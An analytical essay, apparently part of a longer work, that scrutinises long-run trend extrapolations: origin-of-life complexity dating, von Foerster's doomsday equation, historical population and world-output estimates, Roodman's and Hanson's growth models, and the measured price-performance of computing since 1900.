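One of the reviewers, Chris Adami, had helped develop the measure of complexity that Sharov used. He called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data" and compared it to using four of his own marathon times to predict when he would break the world record. He also argued that life must have begun with a sizable genome, because a few nucleotides can't make an organism. Sharov replied that the first living systems may have been a few simple self-copying molecules that didn't need a long sequence. Adami's objection is reasonable, but a larger starting genome wouldn't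 be enough by itself to make Sharov's line begin when the Earth formed, since the first organism would have needed about 43,000 base pairs.

Eugene Koonin, another reviewer, objected that the line combines two different histories. Only prokaryotes existed for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years of life on Earth, and he knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time or later. He thought complexity had risen explosively at first and then stalled until eukaryotes appeared. Sharov answered that prokaryote genomes seem to have grown more slowly than eukaryote genomes, only about 2.5-fold per billion years in bacteria, and that a slower early rate would make life even older. This reasoning leads to an impossible date, because extending the bacterial rate back to one base pair puts the origin of life 17.8 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

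Newer evidence supports Koonin on the uneven rate. Moody and colleagues estimate that LUCA had a genome of 2.75 million base pairs (2.49 to 2.99 million), more than five times Sharov's figure for early prokaryotes and almost the same as his figure for eukaryotes some two billion years later. If the LUCA and eukaryote figures are both right, the measure hardly grew in between. Using LUCA as the oldest point flattens the line so much that the extrapolated origin of life again falls before the origin of the universe. The comparison is uncertain because earlier estimates for LUCA ranged from 80 proteins to 1,529 gene families, and Sharov's eukaryote is a parasite that may have lost genes.

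Moody's team assumed that life couldn't be much older than the Moon, so their date for LUCA can't rule out an origin elsewhere. The large genome they inferred for LUCA also makes Sharov's problem worse. With his original figures, an origin on Earth requires genomes to have grown about six times faster before the first prokaryotes than afterwards. Placing LUCA at 4.2 billion years ago raises that to more than twenty times. The third reviewer, Arcady Mushegian, agreed that early evolution seems overloaded with innovation but considered a period of faster evolution another possible explanation.

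Sharov and Gordon consider such a burst implausible. They argue that each new function takes a long time to develop by trial and error, and that the earliest systems lacked accurate copying and a basic metabolism, which should have made them slower. They also attribute exponential growth to positive feedback, since larger genomes have more genes to duplicate and more roles for new genes to fill. These arguments show that slow early growth is possible, but they don't establish a constant rate. The feedback from accurate copying, for example, could not have operated before accurate copying existed.

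Other measures of complexity give different dates. Sharov and Gordon mention a 2007 study that put the origin of life at 5 to 6 billion years ago, outside their own error range. Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, used several measures, including genome size, gene number and cell mass, and got an average of 8.6 billion years ago. He calls the analysis speculative and lists its assumptions, among them that chemical and biological complexity grow at the same rate. Using several measures gives him more data, but all of his extrapolations depend on that assumption, and the measures are hardly independent because larger cells tend to have more genes.

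Juckett supports the method with the example of computer chips. The trend in transistors per chip, extended backwards, reaches one in about 1949, close to the invention of the transistor. The match is partly luck, since integrated circuits didn't exist in 1949 and engineers had no chip with two or four transistors to improve on.

Sharov and Gordon propose a test of their conclusion. If life came from space, other bodies in the solar system may also have received it, and microbes there should have the same nucleic acids as microbes on Earth and similar genetic machinery. Finding such microbes would not show that life is older than the Earth, because, as Sharov and Gordon acknowledge, organisms may have travelled between Earth and Mars.

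## World population and world output since prehistory

World population and world output are quantities, so curves fitted to them don't depend on anyone's choice of important events. Both have grown faster and faster over the past ten thousand years. But censuses and national accounts cover only a small part of that time, so scholars must estimate the rest.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. Their idea was that people can communicate and cooperate, which fruit flies in a bottle can't, so a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive.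 They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, and a least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.5% a year in 1960.

The paper gave the date an error of ±5.5 years and the exponent an error of ±0.009. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The calculated date, 2026.87, does fall on 13 November, but naming the day was a joke, since the error was several years. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* reports that von Foerster supposedly picked his birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't expect an infinite population. He wanted governments to control population growth,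 which he thought would require halving the birth rate.

World population's growth rate fell behind the equation's before the population itself did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1% a year in 1968. The equation's growth rate passed 2.1% at the end of 1979, so the real rate had fallen behind by then. The population was still ahead because it had grown faster than the equation in the 1960s. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

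Writers disagree about when the population fell below the curve. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates this to about 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?* to about 2000. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms puts the population still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The published formula gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, within 1% of UN estimates, so the population crossed the curve at about that time. The formula's value was then growing only about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the population, so a 3% difference between population estimates moves the crossing by two years.

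The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives 179 billion people for November 2025. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, in line with UN estimates. The formula gives that level for 2004, 22 years too early, which is four times the stated error. UN demographers now expect population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

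Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that their method became more accurate as doomsday approached. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves could predict it to within about ten. These figures measure how precisely the data fix the date if the equation continues to hold. They don't allow for people starting to have fewer children, which is what happened. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, so the cut that von Foerster wanted has taken place.

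### Where the early populations come from

Most modern series for the distant past derive from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The next table compares von Foerster's equation with their figures up to 1900 and UN figures after that. The error ranges come from HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use.

| Date | Estimated population | HYDE's error range | Von Foerster's equation |
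|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | ±100% | 16 million |
| 1 CE | 170 million | ±75% | 95 million |
| 1700 | 610 million | ±25% | 580 million |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | ±5% | 1.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | ±1% | 6.9 billion |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | ±1% | Infinite in November |

The row for 1 CE lies within the period that von Foerster fitted. Since his data were close to the curve, his figures for that date must have been much lower than McEvedy and Jones's. Keeping his doomsday date and drawing the line from their 170 million in 1 CE to his curve's value for 1958 lowers the exponent from 0.99 to 0.82. That change is nearly twenty times his stated error, which covered scatter around the line but not a later revision of the whole early record.

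Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), traces how compilers copied, adjusted and extended each other's figures. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) used McEvedy and Jones's figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900. Angus Maddison, who compiled the standard historical series for national incomes, generally preferred their figures too, but used higher ones for Asia in 1 CE. HYDE combines figures from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and Massimo Livi-Bacci, whose figures seem to be copied from Jean-Noël Biraben. Roodman found no sign that HYDE adds new information, and he warns that its evenly spaced interpolations can be mistaken for data.

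According to Roodman, the available population series rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the series share sources. Estimates also vary much more for early dates. For 1 CE, Maddison's total is around 230 million, a third above McEvedy and Jones's figure, and a US Census Bureau compilation includes estimates from 170 to 400 million. For 10,000 BCE, its estimates range from 1 to 10 million.

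Estimates for still earlier dates come from multiplying an assumed population density by an assumed area. Edward Deevey (1960) used 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres to estimate a population of one million in 300,000 BCE. The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss published a figure of half a million for an earlier period, but Roodman multiplied Weiss's density and area and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Roodman kept Deevey's numbers because nobody had clearly improved on them.

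The economic historian Timothy Guinnane has argued that we do not know these populations. Most places had no census until the last few centuries, so a compiler's figure may rest on little more than an assumption about density or growth, and copying it into a database makes it look like an observation. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones admit that their treatment of the earlier periods is hypothetical but insist that they rarely made numbers up.

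The uncertainty matters more for growth rates than for levels. McEvedy and Jones estimate that there were 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE. These estimates imply that the annual growth rate rose sixteenfold, from 0.0045% in the first five thousand years to 0.07% in the next five thousand. If the first figure were 2 million, which is well within HYDE's range, the rate would have risen only fourfold. If it were 5 million, the population would not have grown between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

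### World output and the assumed incomes behind it

Gross world product (GWP) is population multiplied by average income, and for most of history both numbers are estimates. Maddison calculated GWP for 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820 CE, and for more closely spaced dates after that. The economist Brad De Long (1998) extended an earlier version of Maddison's series back to 1 million BCE.

De Long had no income data for the earlier dates, so he inferred incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per head. He applied this relationship to prehistory, reasoning that people who produce more can feed more children. Roodman doubts that a pattern from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence also held when most people lived at that level. Maddison's later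 estimates show income per head falling from $467 in 1 CE to $453 in 1000, whereas De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. In Roodman's series, output doubles fewer than six times between 1820 and 2000, so the two extra doublings from this adjustment make growth in the industrial era look about a third faster. Goods must have improved before 1800 too, but De Long made no adjustment for that.

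Roodman built his own series from Maddison's incomes. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumed a subsistence income of $400 per person a year in 1990 dollars, so the series starts with 4 million people producing $1.6 billion. Between Maddison's early dates, he assumed that income rises and falls with population. Income in his series therefore falls during the Black Death, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that survivors in Europe earned more, a problem he acknowledges. Because his early GWP figures mostly reflect population, a match between the two curves before 1500 is not separate evidence of acceleration.

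The economic historian Gregory Clark rejected Maddison's figures for the years before 1820 as fictions. His criticism weakens the income estimates more than the general outline. Nobody doubts that the world economy of 1820 was vastly larger than that of 10,000 BCE, or that most people in between lived near subsistence. But the figures can't establish whether growth was steadily accelerating between those dates.

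Papers have fitted different curves to world output. *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (2017) plots one divided by Maddison's world output, which would fall in a straight line if output followed a hyperbola. It finds such a line, with output dropping below the hyperbola from the early 1900s, and concludes that the economy never had separate regimes of stagnation and growth. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) instead describes output up to 1973 as the square of a hyperbola, which it explains by the surplus each person produced above subsistence growing along with the population. Either curve can appear to fit well because there are only five estimates before 1820, with a thousand years between the first two. These estimates can't rule out a long stagnation followed by a takeoff.

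### Roodman's random growth model

Kremer's 1993 paper gave an economic explanation for the population curve. If each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the invention, a larger population makes faster technical progress. Better technology then feeds more people, as long as income stays near subsistence. Kremer tested this by regressing the population growth rate on population size, using data up to 1960, just before fertility fell.

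Roodman applied the same feedback to output:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ

Here y is GWP, B is the strength of the feedback, s is a constant and δ covers steady influences such as depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but output becomes infinite at a finite date if B is greater than 0. With B = 1 and no δ, the curve is a hyperbola. Von Foerster's equation corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and Kremer's preferred estimate of B for population was 1.22.

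Roodman objected that Kremer's method added a random error to each observation without following its consequences. A plague reduces output, and lower output then slows growth for centuries. In Roodman's model, shocks strike at every instant and affect everything that comes later. He works with x = y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows:

dx = (bx + c)dt + √(2ax)·dW

The first term on the right is the steady movement of x, dW is the random shock, and a, b and c are constants. Output becomes infinite when x reaches zero. Financial economists use the same equation for interest rates. Its probabilities are known exactly, so Roodman could calculate the chance that output becomes infinite by any given date.

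He fitted the constants by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed history most probable, given that each observation starts from the one before. His main series has 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In tests on artificial histories with a known B, his estimates of B were typically off by 0.05 and those from Kremer's method by 0.136.

For the real series, the estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median explosion date is 2047, and the 95% confidence interval for that median is 2031 to 2063. This is not a prediction interval for the explosion itself. Under the model, the chance that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure is believable only if the model is exactly right, and Roodman says his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

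He gives old observations less weight because of errors in the data. He weights each observation by 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is its fractional error, based on HYDE's ranges. An observation from 10,000 BCE counts about a third as much as a modern one, and an observation from 1 CE about half as much. This is better than ignoring the errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake shared by all the early figures, most of which come from one source.

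Most of the real series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories, but those histories differ so much that this test is easy to pass. In a sample of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE. The median explosion year for histories starting in 10,000 BCE is 1527 CE.

In his other, harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and checked its forecast for the next observation, starting in 1600. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. A correct model would produce three results in a row above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand tries. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the forecasts. Roodman accepts that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier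 than his model implies.

Growth since Roodman wrote has fallen short of his curve. Without shocks, growth on the curve is 1/(B × years left before the explosion), so an explosion in 2047 implies growth of 8.7% in 2026. An explosion in 2031 implies 36%, and one in 2063 implies 4.9%. World output is growing at about 3%, which on the same curve corresponds to an explosion in the late 2080s. The shortfall is no reason to change the forecast within the model, which bases expected growth on the size of the economy and counts slow years as bad luck, but bad luck is a poor explanation for a shortfall that lasts more than thirty years. In May 2026 Roodman rereleased the technical paper with the 2047 median unchanged.

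He doesn't take the infinity literally either. He thinks it shows that growth is unstable, so output may collapse or surge, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a surge. In one of his simulations, an economy that uses up natural resources takes off and then crashes.

His best argument is theoretical. Standard growth models produce constant growth because economists assume that technology improves at a constant rate. Doubling all the other inputs doubles output, but if a society can also invest output in technology and doubles that too, output quadruples. In his example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. The explosion can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find. In his illustrative model, each advance can make the next one harder, and a parameter φ measures how strongly. Constant output remains unstable as long as φ is above −9, and American data suggest a value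 of about −3.

The historical case against Roodman is that income per head in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. He replies that no equally simple theory explains this steadiness. Population growth is the obvious candidate explanation, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year without lowering income growth. He may be right that no such theory exists, but two centuries of steady growth in the leading economy are better data than anything from before 1500.

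A commenter on the forum version of *Modeling the human trajectory* objected more simply that Kremer's pattern stopped when richer people no longer had more children, and that models of early growth naturally fail at some point, so nobody should puzzle over it for long. Changing the measured quantity from population to output after population had left the curve does look like an attempt to save the model, but Roodman's reason is fair, because output is a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. However, output has been falling behind its curve as well. *Hyperbolic growth* reports that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, apparently for the first time in history. The early data are too sparse to show whether it was the first time, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

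### Jumps between exponential phases

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described the same history as a sequence of exponential phases, one each for hunting, farming and industry. In its simplest form, his model adds up terms that each grow at a constant rate:

y = A₁e^(r₁t) + A₂e^(r₂t) + A₃e^(r₃t)

All three growth terms are present from the start. A faster-growing term is too small to notice for a long time, then overtakes the others and dominates overall growth. Hanson found that output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each phase than in the one before, and increased by a factor of at least a few hundred during each phase.

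Hanson's data are no better than Roodman's. Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* reproduces a newspaper column that describes them as educated guesses. For the period before farming, he used Weiss's half million and a genetic estimate of 20,000 people two million years ago, which covers only the breeding population whose descendants survive. This limitation hardly affects the pace of the hunting phase. Growth from 20,000 people to 4 million by 10,000 BCE means a doubling every 260,000 years, and Deevey's figures give one every 200,000 years. The choice of data matters more for the industrial phase, because Hanson relied mainly on De Long's series, which includes the extra quadrupling.

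In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) rejected the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, partly because the early data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution. He argued that a history of separate accelerations fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration, and collected radiocarbon studies in which farming seems to have brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions. In his view, Kremer's regression shows only that population growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already well known.

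In McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew by about 0.12% a year between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, but by only 0.03% a year between 1 and 800 CE. Von Foerster's curve has growth rising from 0.04% to 0.06% over the same periods. Because the swings in the data are much larger than the trend, they can be read either as noise around a hyperbola or as part of a distinct farming phase, in which growth kept a roughly constant average rate until industry arrived.

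In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but he thinks it more likely that growth within each era was messy, with a rough upper limit that rose in the next era. His account may well be true, but it is so flexible that hardly any data could contradict it.

Roodman similarly complained in the same discussion that any curve will fit if the errors can be anything. A fair comparison therefore needs a stated probability distribution for the errors, which Kremer provided and almost nobody else has. Roodman also thought Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out a singularity. Any B above zero leads to one, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. He accepted, however, that growth may come in episodes, possibly all of them in the past, and called the radiocarbon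 evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper.

Other commenters argued about simplicity. Three exponentials have six adjustable constants, so a good fit is less impressive than the same fit from a curve with three or four. But historians can name particular causes for the farming and industrial revolutions, which makes jumps more believable than the numbers alone would. One commenter suggested that a world total can seem to jump even if no region did. A small region that has long been growing much faster than the rest hardly affects the total until it has become a large part of it. The Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth* cautiously sided with Roodman, judging the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

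Both models imply very large future change. Hanson concluded that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". A phase a hundred times faster than industry would double output in days or weeks. If phases last for a few hundredfold growth, the present one is well advanced, since world output in 2019 was already about 100 times its 1820 level. Roodman adds that if phases continue to get shorter, the phase after the next one could follow within days, and the jumps would then add up to a singularity too. But Hanson's forecast extends a pattern from just two transitions, and his model contains no mechanism that would produce a third. His model does undermine the singularity date, because if growth comes in jumps, a smooth curve through past jumps can't show when the next one is due.

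Better regional evidence might distinguish between the two models, which world totals cannot do. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that the population of northern South America grew by an average of 0.8% a century from about 12,900 to 3,600 years ago, and by 11% a century after that. The growth rate rose about thirteenfold (95% range 8 to 22), and the estimated date of the change ranges from 3,811 to 3,329 years ago.

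At the slower rate, the population took more than nine thousand years to double. If growth depended on local population as in von Foerster's equation, that doubling should have made growth about twice as fast, but it became thirteen times as fast. This favours a jump, at least in one region, but new crops or techniques may have come from elsewhere, in which case the feedback could have operated across a much larger population. The analysis also assumed exactly two exponential phases with one break between them. The narrow date range is therefore meaningful only if there was a break, and the analysis didn't test whether a gradual acceleration would fit as well.

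## The price of computing since 1900

Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on the price of computing rather than on milestones. The usual measure is price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys after inflation. It is much better documented than world output before 1800, because engineers tested most of the computers built since 1945 and recorded what they cost. Nordhaus estimated in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an early version of his 2007 article, that the cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 1.3 trillion since clerks did the work by hand. The boldest forecasts depend on the rate of improvement itself rising, which is far less certain.

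### Where the points come from

Most long charts of computing prices go back to Moravec, who listed 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Nordhaus drew heavily on this list in 2001 and thought the data in Kurzweil's 1999 book were also largely derived from it. An extension of Kurzweil's chart that circulated widely in 2024 adds only the best machines of each period, most recently Nvidia chips and other AI processors. Its last point is a forecast for 2026.

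According to AI Impacts, a series by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT, which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended to 2014, also comes largely from Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom instead used McCallum's list, which doesn't seem to draw directly on Moravec's. Some columns in McCallum's list are headed "Phister79", presumably after a 1979 handbook by Montgomery Phister.

By 2007, Nordhaus had mostly replaced Moravec's data with Weik's army surveys, McCallum's list and Kenneth Knight's work. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes Knight's two datasets, which cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 from 1963 to 1967. Knight recorded how many seconds of computing a dollar would rent, whereas Moravec recorded purchase prices.

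| Series | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 150 machines | Apparently Weik for 1945 to 1961; unexplained before that |
| Kurzweil | Largely Moravec, plus online histories |
| Nordhaus 2001, 107 devices | Largely Moravec, plus his own data on recent machines |
| Koh and Magee | Largely Moravec |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Koh and Magee |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum |
| Nordhaus 2007, 253 devices | Weik, Knight and McCallum, plus his own research on early machines |

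Nordhaus's two versions are therefore a partial check on Moravec. Both show a sharp acceleration in the 1940s and rapid progress ever since, so these findings don't depend on Moravec's list. The versions differ on individual decades, and the slowest postwar decade is the 1960s in the 2001 version but the 1970s in the 2007 version.

AI Impacts suggested that someone check Moravec's data because so many people reuse them. Nordhaus had already verified most of the figures for computers since about 1940, but the original sources didn't explain the earlier figures, and his inquiries to their authors "produced no useful responses". He eventually found at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 machines dated before 1943. He averaged sources that disagreed.

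Some machines appear twice in Nordhaus's table, which provides an accidental test of its errors. The Harvard Mark I and the ASCC Mark 1 are the same computer, but the table lists the first under 1942, at $60,000 per million calculations, and the second under 1944, at $160,000. "BTL Model 1" and "Bell Calculator Model 1" are almost certainly one relay calculator from Bell Telephone Laboratories, listed at $24,000 and $8,700. The Macintosh II of 1987 also has two entries, one nearly twice as fast as the other. The costs in the two early pairs differ by factors of 2.7 and 2.8, in line with the factor of three that Nordhaus reported for early machines.

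### Putting a clerk and a microprocessor on one scale

No single test suits both a clerk with a pencil and a modern processor, so Nordhaus joined several measures end to end. For the early machines, he used Moravec's formula, which divides the information that one operation produces by the average time per operation. The formula takes the information to be 6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2 bits and calculates the average time by assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

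For ENIAC, Nordhaus used an addition time of 0.2 milliseconds, a multiplication time of 3 milliseconds and a memory of 100 bytes. With a 40-bit word, one operation produces 6 + 6.6 + 20 = 32.6 bits and takes 0.55 milliseconds on average, which gives about 59,300 units a second. Nordhaus set 20 million units equal to one MIPS, so ENIAC's rating is 0.0030 MIPS, the same as in his table. (The 2001 version prints the formula with the whole word length instead of half, which would give 0.0048. The table must have used half, as the 2007 article does.)

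The clerk in the table takes 14 seconds to add and more than five minutes to multiply, and is rated at 0.000000017 MIPS. The formula rates the clerk as a very slow computer and leaves out everything else a clerk can do.

The next join is at the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer that computer makers by convention rate at one MIPS. Moravec's formula gives it 1.06 MIPS, so the two scales differ there by only 6 percent. Later machines get their ratings from benchmarks, which are standard programs that testers time. A machine's rating on Dhrystone, a benchmark from 1984, is its speed divided by the VAX's.

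For newer processors, Nordhaus converted scores on the SPEC benchmarks into MIPS. This conversion gave 1.77 MIPS per megahertz of clock speed, while the conversion from the Dhrystone benchmark gave 2.3, which is 30% higher. Six of the nine conversion factors in his appendix come from Moravec's website, so Nordhaus relied on Moravec for more than the list of machines.

The 1.5-gigahertz Pentium 4 of 2001 comes out at 2,810 MIPS, about 170 billion times as powerful as the clerk. The joins can change such ratios noticeably. In the 2001 version, the VAX is 60 million times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, but in the 2007 article it is 150 million times as powerful, even though the person there adds and multiplies faster. A factor of 2.5 is minor over a century, but a 30% error at a join in 2000 could distort the growth rate for the next few years.

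Cost also needs a common unit. AI Impacts noticed that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's main chart seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. The axis is labelled as cost per MIPS, but the table behind it gives the cost of a million calculations, which is one MIPS running for one second. The Pentium 4 cost $1,620, or 58 cents per MIPS of capacity. Nordhaus charged 40% of the price to each year of use, for interest and depreciation, and spread it over 2,000 hours, or 7.2 million seconds. A million calculations therefore cost about $3 × 10⁻⁸, or $4.5 × 10⁻⁸ with operating costs. The cost per MIPS is about 13 million times higher, which explains the seven orders of magnitude. The labelling error doesn't affect the slope of the line.

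### Was there a trend before 1940?

The shape of Kurzweil's chart, which starts in 1900, depends heavily on the first forty years. If price-performance was already improving slowly in that period, the whole century can look like one smoothly steepening curve, but if it was flat, the curve bends sharply around 1940.

According to the caption to Moravec's chart, mechanical and electromechanical calculators brought a thousandfold gain in speed over manual methods from 1900 to 1940. Nordhaus, using much the same data, found "perhaps a factor of 10" between a skilled clerk and the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, and almost no change in the cost of a calculation. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In Nordhaus's averages for typical machines, speed rose 13-fold between 1900 and 1940, but the price of a machine rose 16-fold, so the faster machines were not better value. Muehlhauser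 and Rieber's series lies in between, with price-performance improving tenfold every twenty years.

Nordhaus's table has seven machines dated from 1911 to 1940, and all seven are among the eight for which he found no reliable data. Choosing between the smooth curve and the corner therefore depends on figures he couldn't verify.

### Estimated rates of improvement

The main estimates of the average rate since 1940 are close. Nordhaus's estimate shares some data with Muehlhauser and Rieber's, but Sandberg and Bostrom found an only slightly slower rate using McCallum's list.

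*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It uses SPEC scores for ordinary processors (CPUs) and data from Epoch AI for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Its tables label the rates as percentages, but the figures are hundredths of an order of magnitude, so a printed rate of 14% a year means the price of computing falls by 28% a year.

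| Series | Measure | Period | Years per tenfold gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus 2001 | MIPS | 1940–2001 | 5 | Not given |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | Not given |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | Since the 1940s | 5.6 | 5.3–5.9 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS | Since the 1940s | 7.7 | 6.5–9.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | SPEC | 2000–2005 | 5.1 | 4.5–6.0 |
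| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | SPEC | 2005–2015 | 11 | 10–12 |
| Coyle and Hampton, CPUs | SPEC | 2015–2022 | 71 | 40–310 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | FLOPS | 2006–2015 | 7.0 | 6.2–8.1 |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | FLOPS | 2015–2022 | 12 | 9–20 |

FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measure how fast a computer does arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. Sandberg and Bostrom's two intervals come from the same list of machines but don't overlap, so the choice of measure matters more than the sampling error of either estimate. They also found that FLOPS rise as MIPS to the power of 0.89. This would lengthen the 5.6 years for MIPS to about 6.3 for FLOPS, which explains only a third of the difference.

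The figure of 71 years for recent CPUs is an average of four benchmarks with very different trends. Price-performance improved tenfold every 20 years on integer work spread across many cores, but got worse on single floating-point tasks. Coyle and Hampton think AI demand and the chip shortages after 2020 may have raised the price of processors that are good at such tasks. Many of their prices come from Amazon and eBay listings, which reflect temporary shortages.

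A Wikipedia list shows a much faster rate, a tenfold gain every 3.9 years over 54 years. AI Impacts considered the list dubious. Its researchers spent half an hour trying to confirm the 2015 entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than any price they could find. Their own estimate for about 2011 to 2017 was a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, similar to Coyle and Hampton's for GPUs.

### Is the growth rate itself growing?

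Kurzweil and Moravec both described computing as growing faster than exponentially, a claim usually stated as a double exponential. The next table compares Moravec's growth rates with those that Nordhaus calculated in 2001, largely from the same machines.

| Period | Moravec, growth per year | Nordhaus, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 19% (speed only) | −1% |
| 1940s | 41% | 76% |
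| 1950s | 41% | 53% |
| 1960s | 41% | 21% |
| 1970s | 41% | 37% |
| 1980s | 59% | 88% |
| 1990s | 100% | 84% |

Moravec's figures rise steadily, as a double exponential requires. But he used a single average for 1940 to 1980, so his figures don't show that progress was almost as fast in the 1940s as in the 1990s. In Nordhaus's figures, growth jumps in the 1940s, slows for two decades and then recovers. A straight line fitted to his six growth rates since 1940 slopes slightly upward, but the slope is smaller than its standard error.

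Nordhaus saw "a definite acceleration after 1980", and in 2001 it was reasonable to expect further acceleration. But in his early version, only the jump in 1940 is statistically clear. The change in 1980 has a p-value of 0.097, so chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in ten. His regression has an R² of 0.964, yet the price of a typical machine still differs from the fitted line by a factor of five.

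Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, made a more formal case for acceleration. They examined six series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and rejected constant exponential growth in all of them. They could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times. Their data came from Koh and Magee, so the computing series rests largely on Moravec. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and a single jump around 1940 would be enough to rule out a constant growth rate over such a long period. Rejecting constant exponential growth doesn't establish that growth will keep accelerating.

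*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, added a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and extended the double exponential to 2030. This curve gave roughly a 1,000-fold improvement in seven years, whereas an ordinary exponential gave only about tenfold.

The post calls its curve "eyeballed" and its numbers rough. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The post puts the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, and at that rate the gain by 2030 would be 185-fold. A 1,000-fold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years, so the doubling time would have to shrink by much more than the century-long curve implies.

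The post's best argument is that short series capture only one technology. Each technology improves quickly and then levels off, so a forecaster who looks only at GPUs will miss whatever replaces them. Earlier, vacuum tubes replaced relays, and transistors replaced tubes. According to the post, anyone in the past hundred years who used an exponential to forecast a decade ahead would have been too pessimistic every time.

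Nordhaus's rates don't support that conclusion, because extending each decade's growth rate through the next produces errors in both directions, often large ones. The forecasts would have been too optimistic by a factor of 4 for the 1950s and 10 for the 1960s, too pessimistic by a factor of 3 for the 1970s and 25 for the 1980s, and slightly too optimistic for the 1990s.

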